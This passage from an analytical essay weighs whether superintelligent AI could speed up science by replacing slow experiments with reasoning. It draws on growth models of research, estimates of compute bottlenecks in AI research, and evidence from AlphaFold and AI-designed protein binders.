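Yudkowsky and Soares make the most careful version of the case in their 2025 supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that minds a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. Another of their pages, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, estimates that AIs on existing hardware could think at least 10,000 times faster than people, so a year's thought would take less than an hour. They expect such minds to work on shortening the wait for experiments in the six ways listed here, each with the conditions under which it would work.

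| Method | Effect | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer in earlier observations | Removes a round | The observations already separate the rival answers |
| Find a faster test that is equally reliable | Shortens a round | Someone has checked it against the slow test |
| Run many quick, unreliable tests at once | Shortens a round | The tests don't all err in the same way |
| Combine complicated tests and untangle the data | Removes rounds | The separate effects leave distinguishable traces |
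| Build devices that experiment faster | Shortens later rounds | The devices don't take too many rounds to develop |
| Build something that works under any of the ten best guesses | Skips tests | The truth is among the guesses |

Combining unreliable tests can give a reliable answer if their errors are independent. If a quick test is right 70 per cent of the time, for example, the majority verdict of 25 such tests is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if every test uses cells in a dish, and the drug does harm only after the liver has changed it, all 25 can be wrong together. Similarly, statisticians can measure the separate effects of seven factors in only eight runs if the factors don't interact, but in living things they often do.

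Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a faster device could be a bacterium with the genetic code for many drugs at once, or one that responds to radio signals from an AI. Either could save a lot of laboratory time, but developing the bacterium would first require experiments.

Their main historical example is Einstein's theory of general relativity. They say that it wasn't tested on new data for eight years, until photographs of the 1919 eclipse showed starlight bending around the Sun, and that this delay held up no real progress. The theory already explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. They argue that scientists insist on new observations partly to guard against bias and cheating, and that a better reasoner could do without this safeguard.

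The count of eight years is right only if it starts in 1911, when Einstein predicted about half the correct bending of light. He corrected the figure in 1915, when he completed the theory, less than four years before the eclipse test. That correction came from further thought and not from a photograph, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But anyone who had relied on his reasoning in 1911 would have had the wrong number. The wait also did little harm because nobody needed the answer to design the next experiment, whereas drug developers often do.

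Einstein needed few new observations, but he could draw on centuries of astronomy and on a theory of electromagnetism that rested on decades of experiments, so it is also misleading to say that he worked from very little data. The same astronomical data had already misled Urbain Le Verrier, an excellent scientist. He explained the odd motion of Uranus by an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he predicted. He then explained the drift in Mercury's orbit the same way, but astronomers searched in vain for decades for the planet he proposed, Vulcan. A better reasoner might have thought of curved space as an alternative, but someone would still have had to look for Vulcan to rule it out.

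Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilisation with spaceflight could have tested Einstein's theory in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites. The comparison is quick, but nobody had a satellite until 1957. They also cite the GPS engineers, who prepared for the possibility that satellite clocks would follow Einstein's theory and the possibility that they wouldn't. On a test satellite launched in 1977, the engineers left the relativistic correction off for about three weeks, measured the drift and then switched the correction on. Because they had planned for both results, they didn't need to launch a second satellite, but they still ran the experiment in orbit.

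Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as an example of people who kept finding and removing bottlenecks. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and $3 billion, and it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Yudkowsky and Soares say that improved methods and equipment allowed the project to map most of the genome in its last two years. Clever people designed those improvements, so the project shows that intelligence can remove bottlenecks through better machines, given a large budget to pay for them. But two years is a modest gain on a fifteen-year plan, and the work was unusually easy to divide because laboratories could read different stretches of DNA at the same time. The machines of the time couldn't read about 8 per cent of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches, and researchers didn't publish a complete sequence until 2022.

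Space probes show how thought can replace some tests. Software engineers experiment constantly because they lose little when an attempt fails. Losing a probe is expensive, so its designers think much harder beforehand and equip it with general-purpose instruments they can direct from Earth. The number of trials people run therefore depends partly on how much they lose when one fails, and a mind that could think through far more before each trial would presumably run fewer. Some failures also came from errors in reasoning. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a mix-up of metric and imperial units, which a more careful reasoner would have caught without any experiment. But probe designers work with well-understood physics and test their hardware on the ground before launch, while someone looking for a treatment for a disease that nobody understands has neither advantage.

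Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate how much time better reasoning would save. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, calls in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* for people to work out detailed engineering routes to technologies such as nanotechnology. They could then ask how much sooner a large number of AIs would develop these technologies, working at human speed or a hundred times faster. Epoch AI could think of only one example of such work.

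## The case for fast but limited acceleration

Some people who expect a great deal from AI agree with nearly everything Kelly said about slow cells and missing data. They think these obstacles will limit the pace of science, but that it will still be far faster than today's. The best-known statement of this view is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology. He predicts that AI will fit the next fifty to a hundred years of biological progress into five to ten.

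### Returns to intelligence

Amodei counts time from the arrival of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works ten to a hundred times faster than a person. It has no body, but it can direct people and laboratory equipment. He rejects both the idea that such an AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

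Economists ask how much one more worker or machine would add to output if everything else stayed the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei asks the same question about intelligence and lists five things that would limit a very intelligent AI. The table gives his reasons for each limit and how he thinks intelligence could loosen it over time.

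| Limit | Why it holds | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals run at a fixed pace, and many experiments build on earlier ones | Tests on cells that replace tests on live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them | Faster construction of a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Some systems are chaotic, and in living things thousands of effects overlap | In biology, tools that isolate one effect at a time |
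| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and trial rules change slowly | Better trial procedures, or science that needs fewer trials |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy | Nothing |

Some of these limits are much firmer than others. No discovery will change the speed of light, and chaos is nearly as hard to overcome. If the errors in a forecast grow tenfold each day, measurements a million times more precise keep the forecast useful for only six more days. Slow experiments and missing data, the limits Kelly stresses most, are less firm. Amodei expects them to severely limit a powerful AI at first, then less and less as it develops new methods.

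His forecast for biology depends on his estimate that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field. These discoveries are often new ways to measure or alter living things. He thinks more and better researchers could make them at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than long searches, and many could have come years earlier. For example, he says scientists took 25 years to see that they could use CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, to edit genes.

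The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. In 1987 researchers had only noticed odd repeats in a bacterium's DNA. An experiment published in 2007 showed that the repeats were part of an immune system, and the editing tool followed in 2012. A cleverer researcher might have guessed the repeats' purpose sooner, but much of the 25 years was spent finding out what they did. Repeated success by the same people is also ambiguous evidence, because scientists who make one great discovery usually get a better laboratory for the next.

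Amodei says he is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. Both would need science to go at least a hundred times faster, but each line of research also has a minimum length. If a project needs eight successive rounds of six months, it takes four years whether the AI runs one such project or ten thousand. More copies of the AI can therefore multiply the progress made in a decade, even though none of these projects would finish in the first year.

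The same delay affects Amodei's boldest prediction, that human lifespan will double to about 150. He admits that researchers might achieve this within the decade without knowing it, because people would still have to live that long. He hopes for a reliable early marker of ageing, but researchers would first have to check it against actual lifespans, as with Kelly's mice.

Others think he is too cautious. A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, asks how anyone could be confident that these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. Amodei doesn't claim that they can't, but he also doesn't calculate how quickly an AI would get around them.

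### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, do offer a calculation. They ask how much research effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into ten years, and whether AI could supply it. Their model is a standard one from the economics of growth:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β).

A is the level of technology, measured by how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. S is research effort, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast. The exponent β, set at 2.4, accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so each time technology doubles, the same effort yields progress only about a fifth as fast.

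MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research effort normally grows by 4 per cent a year. The model then gives steady technological growth of 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year, and a century of progress means a hundred years at that rate. For technology to advance ten times faster immediately, effort must jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Ideas then also get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort must grow by 40 per cent a year to keep up the pace. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of 21.5 × 29, or about 620 times. If effort rises smoothly instead, they find that it has to double roughly every year, an increase of about 1,000 times over the decade.

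They think AI could supply far more than this. They start from the point at which AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers together. In their conservative case, developers can no longer train larger models, but algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year and the computing power available to run AI doubles. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times in a decade. Fed into the model, that yields more than three hundred years of progress. (A later passage gives the conservative figure as ten billion, but ten million is what the components multiply to.)

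So far the model treats research as pure thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that research also takes experiments, equipment and waiting, and they raise the required increase from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold to allow for this. In the main text they justify the extra factor of ten only by saying they are "being conservative".

A footnote offers some support. It splits research effort into cognitive work C and physical work and equipment P:

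S = C^0.7 × P^0.3.

The 0.7 comes from the share of research spending that goes on labour. If P stays fixed, C has to grow more to make up for it. In the footnote's calculation, the initial jump must be 3.73 times larger, and cognitive effort must then grow about 43 per cent faster each year. Combining the two, which the footnote doesn't do, raises the requirement of 620 to about 9,800 and the requirement of 1,000 to about 19,000. A factor of ten is therefore roughly right under this formula, but not conservative.

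It hardly matters if the tenfold allowance for physical work is somewhat too low. Pure thought needs a thousandfold increase and a ten-million-fold increase is available, so the allowance could be as high as 10,000 before the conservative case fell short. Equivalently, the exponent on cognitive work could fall from 0.7 to about 0.43.

The conclusion is much more sensitive to the shape of the formula. Suppose a larger workforce first does the tasks that can be done in parallel, until nearly all that remains is experiments that must happen in sequence. In another footnote, prompted by the economist Philip Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse model this by making progress depend on the logarithm of effort, so that each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. Ten million times the effort then raises technological growth from 1.5 per cent a year to 19.6 per cent, thirteen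 times the normal rate, but only at the end of the decade. If effort rises fivefold each year, growth averages about 10.6 per cent, which adds up to seventy years of progress instead of three hundred. Even this estimate leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede that with this formula their case "no longer seems clear".

They also argue that physical limits wouldn't hold back progress so much. If experiments were the scarce resource, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing the best ones. Researchers could also get more out of old data, use simulations where they are good enough, and move workers from desks to laboratories. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't include an estimate of how large the gain would be.

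Finally, they argue that progress is an average over all fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy subjects could supply a century of progress even if medicine made none. This makes the forecast easier to fulfil but less relevant to Kelly's examples.

### The scarcest input

Averages can also mislead about the economy. The economist William Baumol argued in 1967 that industries whose productivity rises quickly tend to shrink as a share of the economy, because their products get cheap. Industries that improve slowly take up a growing share and hold back overall growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) apply this to AI and suggest that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

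How much this matters depends on how easily one input can replace another. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity production function, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write as

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

F is research effort and L is cognitive work. K is computing power in their paper, but it could equally be laboratories and experiments. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much K counts relative to L. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one input replaces the other. For example, if wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of equipment, firms raise their ratio of equipment to workers by σ per cent. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the type that MacAskill and Moorhouse use in their first footnote.

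The table shows research effort when cognitive work grows but physical inputs don't, with γ = 0.3 and both inputs starting at 1.

| Elasticity | Cognitive work × 10 | Cognitive work × 1,000 | Cognitive work × 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2 (easy substitution) | 6.3 | 503 | 4.9 million |
| σ = 1 | 5.0 | 126 | 79,000 |
| σ = 0.5 (hard substitution) | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

For the thousandfold case with easy substitution, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is 1/2, so F = (0.3 + 0.7 × √1,000)² ≈ 503. With hard substitution, the exponent is −1, so F = 1/(0.3 + 0.7/1,000) ≈ 3.33. This second formula is Amdahl's law again, with physical work as the part that isn't sped up. Research effort can never exceed 1/0.3 times its starting level, and almost three-quarters of the possible gain comes from the first tenfold increase in thought.

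Under hard substitution, the extra factor of ten in MacAskill and Moorhouse's model would be useless, as would an extra factor of a billion. Raising research effort a thousandfold would require about 300 times as many laboratories, instruments and experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect investment in physical equipment to rise steeply, so they could still be right, but their forecast would then depend on how fast people and robots can build things.

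In *Past Automation and Future AI*, the slides for a talk, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call production with σ below 1 "weak links". Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output, so at σ = 0.5 an unlimited supply of free software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. In a related paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that growth can't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he accepts that AI is likely to be the most transformative technology of the modern era.

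The forecasts from this work vary widely. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes figures from Jones and Tonetti's paper in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent, mainly on the expectation that automation will come sooner.

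Jones and Tonetti fit their model to the history of American industry. They report in their abstract that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks, so most of the benefit of automation comes from giving work to machines that keep improving. This is good evidence about the economy as a whole, but weaker about laboratories. Economic output is also a poor way to answer Kelly's question, because a cheap pill that cured a common cancer could save millions of lives and barely change output.

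The elasticity may also change with time. A laboratory that gains a thousand brilliant assistants can't do much with them in the first week if every instrument is in use. Over ten years, it could redesign the instruments. This is what Amodei means when he says that intelligence gets around its limits.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, expect a slower course. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products from them, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last step has historically taken decades. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity for almost forty years, until their owners rebuilt them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developers of self-driving cars had to gather experience on real roads slowly because mistakes could kill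 people. They also reject the premise that an AI will soon outthink everyone at nearly everything, so they disagree with Amodei about more than bottlenecks. Their historical evidence is mostly about adoption. It is a good reason to expect a long wait before hospitals everywhere use a new treatment, but a weaker guide to how long the discovery would take.

### If reasoning were abundant

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) asks what would limit science if machines did nearly all computer-based scientific work better and more cheaply than people. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, names four things that would stay scarce: good choices about what to study, access to the physical world, proof that a claim is true, and institutions that can take responsibility for acting on it.

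Mathematics gives an early look at research with almost no physical work. The degree–diameter problem asks how large a network can be if each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a given number of steps. A public table lists the best known answers for 126 versions of the problem. People logged 192 new records in 80 of those versions between the start of 2026 and 7 October. DeBardeleben cautions that old records are incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove AI was the cause. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and in October 2026 it released 722 mathematical manuscripts by the model. An average result took about as much computation as one of OpenAI's commercial products uses in three hours. Software has checked many of the proofs, but the rest may contain errors, and mathematicians now have more results than they can readily review.

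DeBardeleben accepts that a brilliant AI would make it easier to choose projects and check results, but he argues that it couldn't supply a measurement that nobody has made. Telescopes have limited observing time, and some events happen only once. He expects automated laboratories to help most where samples and procedures are standard, and much less where scientists depend on large facilities or unique observations.

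*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) makes the related argument, in an appendix, that intelligence is most valuable when the possibilities are vast and tests are slow. If tests were quick and cheap, a mediocre researcher could try everything, and intelligence would hardly matter. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, cites an estimate of about 10³³ drug-like molecules. But slow tests delay even a person or machine that chooses them well, so an AI can be far ahead of its rivals and still take a long time to get results.

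He illustrates this with a simulation in which an agent tests one hypothesis at a time. A more intelligent agent picks the most productive hypothesis more often, but its tests take just as long. When each test took 100 units of time, an agent that chose well 90 per cent of the time finished 8.9 times as fast as one that did so 10 per cent of the time. Even an agent that always chose well needed 902 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one unit.

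In both cases the perfect agent needed about nine tests, a number that follows from the simulation's assumptions. Every advance requires a test, no agent can run two at once, and none can learn anything by reasoning alone, as Luuk acknowledges. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute these assumptions. The simulation shows that intelligence can't remove the waiting if some tests are unavoidable, but it can't show how many are.

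### AI research and its computing power

AI research requires experiments, though not on cells or animals. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train a model with it, and that takes computing power. Even if AI systems did all the thinking in an AI company, a shortage of computing power might keep them from improving themselves quickly.

Whitfill and Wu apply the production function to this case, with K as the computing power available for research. They suppose that AI systems can fully replace human researchers while the supply of chips stays fixed. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible, provided ideas don't get harder to find too quickly, because better algorithms could let more AI researchers run on the same chips, and those researchers could improve the algorithms again. If σ is below 1, an explosion could happen only if ideas got easier to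 find as algorithms improved. They find that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

One study estimated σ from figures on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The estimate was 2.58, which means that thought can readily replace computing power.

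But AI models have also become much larger. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, each experiment gets more expensive even as computing gets cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

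The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions, and neither is reliable. Both use only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year, warning that this assumption could be badly wrong. Using a single ratio holds the number of large experiments constant, although the second estimate is supposed to measure the effect of changes in that number.

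Newer figures are inconclusive. DeBardeleben reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI work for every human working day, and that researchers who ran experiments were each running a record number. More computing power may explain part of the increase in experiments.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their more than twenty co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They think an explosion is possible, and cite estimates that improvements in AI would add research labour faster than ideas got harder to find. If that continued after full automation and nothing else interfered, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They say the evidence is mixed on whether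 computing power would limit this acceleration. Researchers can sometimes use small experiments to predict results in large models, which would save a lot of computing power, but nobody knows how reliable these predictions remain as models grow.

Chan and colleagues write that "we lack direct evidence" of how much steps that take a long time could hold AI research back. The most important of these steps is the training run for a new model, which can last three months or more. Ten generations trained one after another, at three months each, would take two and a half years, however fast the AI thought between runs. Developers can improve an existing model without starting again, and more efficient methods could shorten the runs, but it is unclear how far either approach can go.

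## Proteins: how far existing data replaced experiments

In the 2008 scenario, the AI's first scientific achievement is solving protein folding. Real AI systems have since solved much of that problem, so proteins are a good test of whether existing data can replace new experiments.

A protein's amino acid sequence is easy to find because DNA encodes it and sequencing DNA has become cheap. Public databases now hold hundreds of millions of sequences. The protein's shape is much harder to find. Proteins are too small to see through an ordinary microscope, so most known structures come from X-ray crystallography. Researchers purify the protein, crystallize it, and record the pattern that X-rays make as they scatter off the crystal. The detector measures how strong the scattered waves are but not how their peaks line up, and researchers need both to work out the shape. They get the missing information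 from further measurements or from the known structure of a similar protein.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, report that determining a single protein structure by experiment can take months to years and cost $100,000 or more. Structure prediction instead computes the protein's shape from its sequence.

### Why people doubted it

In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a small protein of 100 amino acids could take about 10⁴⁷ shapes. At 10¹³ shapes a second, trying them all would take 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Real proteins fold quickly, so they don't search this way, but researchers still didn't know how to calculate their final shapes.

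In online debates about AI between 2008 and 2013, some doubters also pointed out that finding the lowest-energy shape in standard simplified models of a protein is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. The usual reply was that nature doesn't solve the hardest cases either, since a protein that didn't fold reliably would be useless to a cell. Evolution also improves proteins mostly by small changes, which couldn't work if every small change scrambled the whole shape. So there had to be regular patterns linking sequence to shape, and a good enough system might learn them. The reply was sound, but it didn't indicate how many examples the system would need.

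Early progress was discouraging. Since 1994, researchers have compared their methods every two years in the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP). Entrants predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. The main score, from 0 to 100, is roughly the percentage of amino acids placed close to their correct positions. Assessors considered a score of 90 as accurate as an experiment. Hill and Stein report that the winning teams' average score rarely exceeded 40 until 2016.

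### AlphaFold 2 and the data behind it

At CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, DeepMind's first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 out of 100 for accuracy in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. John Moult, a founder of CASP, said the prediction problem was "in some sense" solved.

AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's amino acid sequence, retrieves related sequences from other organisms, and lines them up to show which positions change together. If species with a bulky amino acid at position 30 tend to have a small one at position 85, the two probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. A neural network combines many such clues to produce coordinates for the atoms, then refines them by processing its own output a few more times. It also gives each amino acid a confidence score, which tends to be low where the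 prediction is wrong.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where structural biologists have deposited the structures they solve since the early 1970s. It also added some of the network's own most confident predictions to the training data. When predicting a structure, AlphaFold 2 can start from the solved structure of a similar protein, but it does nearly as well without one.

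Researchers have solved about 130,000 distinct protein structures by experiment. At $100,000 each, these would have cost $13 billion over half a century. This is only a rough estimate of what AlphaFold 2's training examples cost. It may be too high because DeepMind used only structures released by April 2018, or too low because $100,000 is the low end of the price. By July 2022, DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, or about 1,500 for each structure solved by experiment. Solving them all by experiment at $100,000 each would have cost $20 trillion.

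For a great many proteins, then, the existing data did contain the answers, contrary to what Kelly claimed. No person could extract them, but a machine did, without a new experiment on each protein. This was possible only because thousands of laboratories had already run experiments on other proteins and put the results in one place. Few fields have a similar collection of data, and nobody has, for example, 130,000 measured examples of how a treatment changes human lifespan.

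### The argument over nanobots

Both sides cite AlphaFold as evidence, and they argued about it in the discussion below *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*. The post's author expects that an AI would still need experiments to design a self-replicating machine, even if it used simulations or started from living cells. Simulations often rely on models that experimenters have adjusted to fit their data. An AI that started from living cells would have to get them to communicate with each other and with the AI, which the author considers a huge research project.

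Yudkowsky replied that this style of reasoning would have led people in 2008 to conclude that even a superintelligence couldn't solve protein folding, and that people did tell him so. He thought then that predicting structures was the hardest step on the path to nanotechnology, so he claimed only that a superintelligence could do it for special proteins, chosen because they folded predictably. A system far below superintelligence later predicted the structures of natural proteins in general, using patterns in an existing database. Yudkowsky says that a sceptic who had foreseen this, and had still ruled out the special cases, would have "a leg to stand on", but he strongly doubts that any sceptic would have predicted it.

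It is hard to know how common the old doubts were. A commenter who mostly agrees with Yudkowsky also remembered folding as controversial, but had more trouble than expected finding examples. Yudkowsky's point is still a good reply to anyone who infers from the complexity of molecules that only an experiment could reveal how they behave. It is weaker as a forecast about nanomachines, because AlphaFold 2 needed the archive as well as a good learning method, and no such archive exists for machines that nobody has built.

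The post's author replied that proteins are an easier case because they consist of a few standard parts that stick together in fairly predictable ways, and that knowing a protein's shape often doesn't reveal what it does. To design a new kind of molecular machine, the author argued, the AI would have to make and measure those particular molecules. Like Kelly, the author pointed to particle physics, which needs accelerators. In the author's view, even ten thousand simultaneous attempts wouldn't be enough, because the designs would all depend on data that nobody has collected.

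The commenter on Yudkowsky's side compared this to someone in the 1500s saying that people will never know what the Sun is made of because they can't go there and take samples. Astronomers later worked it out from sunlight, so the comparison is a fair warning against calling a measurement irreplaceable. But they needed a new instrument, the spectroscope, and laboratory measurements of the light that each element gives off.

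Another commenter asked whether the AI would run simulations or design the proteins "in its head", and Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence would simply compute whatever it needed to know in an efficient way. Someone objected that some problems, such as Bitcoin mining, have no known shortcut. A more optimistic commenter argued that approximate methods in chemistry already give fairly accurate results for many molecules, and that an AI could check better methods against measurements that are already online, such as how water heats up. The commenter added that the AI would need the most demanding calculations only for the basic components of a design, which it could then treat as finished parts. Another commenter objected that an AI might need nanotechnology to build the computers on which to design nanotechnology.

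### How errors compound

One of Yudkowsky's critics argued that AlphaFold 2 still makes too many mistakes for a design to work without tests. It is less reliable in long loops, for example, and at the time nobody could predict well how proteins fold when they interact. If an AI plans a long series of steps and nobody tests any of them until the end, the errors compound.

If a plan has n steps that each work with probability p, independently of the others, the whole plan works with probability pⁿ. With twenty steps that each work 90 per cent of the time, the plan has about a 12 per cent chance of working (0.9²⁰). If someone tests each step and repeats it until it works, completing all twenty takes about 22 attempts on average, or a little over two months at three days per attempt.

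A better reasoner would make fewer mistakes. If each step works 99 per cent of the time, all twenty steps work 82 per cent of the time. The AI could also prepare several ways to carry out each step. With three independent methods that each work 90 per cent of the time, a step fails once in a thousand times, and the whole plan works 98 per cent of the time. But if all three methods depend on the same wrong belief about a molecule, they will fail together.

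Yudkowsky's defender made a similar point, that a design can be reliable even when part of its behavior is unpredictable, using two examples from Drexler's book *Radical Abundance*. In a chain of pool ball collisions, each collision magnifies the error in the first shot, and after about ten even the random motion of heat would decide the outcome. Water swirling inside a pipe is also unpredictable, but it still comes out of the tap because the pipe confines it. Engineers similarly build in safety margins to allow for what they can't predict. The post's author agreed, but replied that engineers find reliable designs through a lot of experimentation, as they did with the transistor.

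The defender wouldn't bet at even odds either way on whether a superintelligence could build nanobots without first running its own experiments, but if forced to choose would say it could. Yudkowsky and Soares are somewhat less cautious in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their best guess is that such engineering is mostly a matter of thinking and that the testing phase needn't be "all that long". But they also write that a first idea for a very new and complex design will almost certainly run into problems, which implies more than one round of testing.

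### What happened in laboratories

Hill and Stein found no noticeable decline in new experimental protein structures after July 2021, when DeepMind released its first 365,000 predicted structures. They looked at some 61,600 structures that researchers deposited between 2017 and early 2024. The number of papers reporting such experiments didn't fall either. If predictions had simply replaced measurements, structural biologists should have measured fewer proteins.

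Structural biologists did use the predictions, but mostly to help with their experiments. Hill and Stein found a sharp rise in the use of existing structures as starting points, mainly for proteins with no similar measured structure, where an AI prediction could serve instead. *In the AlphaFold era, when is experimental phasing of protein crystals still required?* re-examined crystal structures that had needed extra X-ray measurements to recover missing information about the waves. For 87 per cent of them, an AlphaFold model with little or no editing would now be enough without the extra measurements. AlphaFold has therefore shortened many of these experiments, but someone still has to grow the crystal and put it in an X-ray beam.

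The count may have stayed steady partly out of habit. Hill and Stein point out that specialists with secure jobs may keep doing the work they trained for, even if it has become less useful, and may come to trust predictions more as the models improve. The total could also stay the same while researchers switch to different proteins. Hill and Stein found little sign that researchers had moved towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, but they cite another 2026 study, by Qian, in which researchers did turn away from well-predicted ones. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) tracked 245,396 structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out.

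AlphaFold also seems to have increased other kinds of research. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no measured structure before 2021 with proteins that did, for which predictions added little new information. Basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the others. For example, Andrea Pauli's laboratory, which studies how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish, knew that an egg protein called Bouncer was essential but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for another protein, Tmem81, led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins formed a group that Bouncer recognised. They then checked this with experiments they might never have tried without the prediction.

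Hill and Stein found no similar increase in early drug research in the first three years, although their data are noisy and omit much of what companies do in private. They suspect biologists must first learn more about what the proteins with newly available structures do. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) links 550,000 publications to AlphaFold 2, directly or indirectly. This count measures how widely scientists use it, but not how much time it saves them.

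Some of AlphaFold's weaknesses match gaps in the Protein Data Bank. Crystal structures make up about 85 per cent of the archive, according to *Toward experiment-guided AlphaFold*, from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. A crystal holds a protein nearly still, and the more flexible parts are often missing from the resulting structure, although a protein's movements are essential to its function. An international team is now using experimental data to guide AlphaFold towards a range of shapes instead of a single one. This supports the view that data as well as intelligence limited AlphaFold, since the method that worked so well on rigid shapes needs new measurements to describe moving ones.

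### Designing new proteins

The AI in the 2008 scenario must also invent proteins that do a particular job. The simplest job is sticking to a chosen target, and proteins that do this are called binders. Antibodies are the binders that the immune system makes, and many modern drugs are antibodies. The hit rate, which is the share of designs that work in the laboratory, directly measures how far computation can replace experiments, because every failure is a design that the computer got wrong.

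Early design campaigns screened 10,000 to 100,000 candidates to find binders, according to Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*. The paper comes from Anthropic and describes a test of the company's own models. The models received detailed general instructions, chose where on each target to aim, ran existing open-source design programs, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target after 24 to 48 hours. Two outside laboratories made and tested them. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, a hit rate of 27 per cent, and the models found at least one binder for 14 of 15 targets. Among the designs that they ranked first, about half bound. (A sixteenth target clumped together during the tests, so its 120 designs gave no usable result.)

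One of these targets, the protein RBX1, had recently been the subject of an open competition in which 9 of 245 new designs bound to it. The models produced 90 designs, of which 28 bound. The comparison wasn't controlled, and the models' reading material included results from the competition, so they could learn from other people's experiments.

Success rates for individual targets varied widely around the average. On one target, 72 of 90 designs bound, and on another none of 90 did. If each of those 90 designs had an independent 27 per cent chance of binding, the odds of all of them failing would have been about one in two trillion, so the method must have had a problem specific to that target. The computer's confidence scores for the three worst targets were only slightly below those for some successful ones, so nobody could have reliably identified the failures without laboratory tests.

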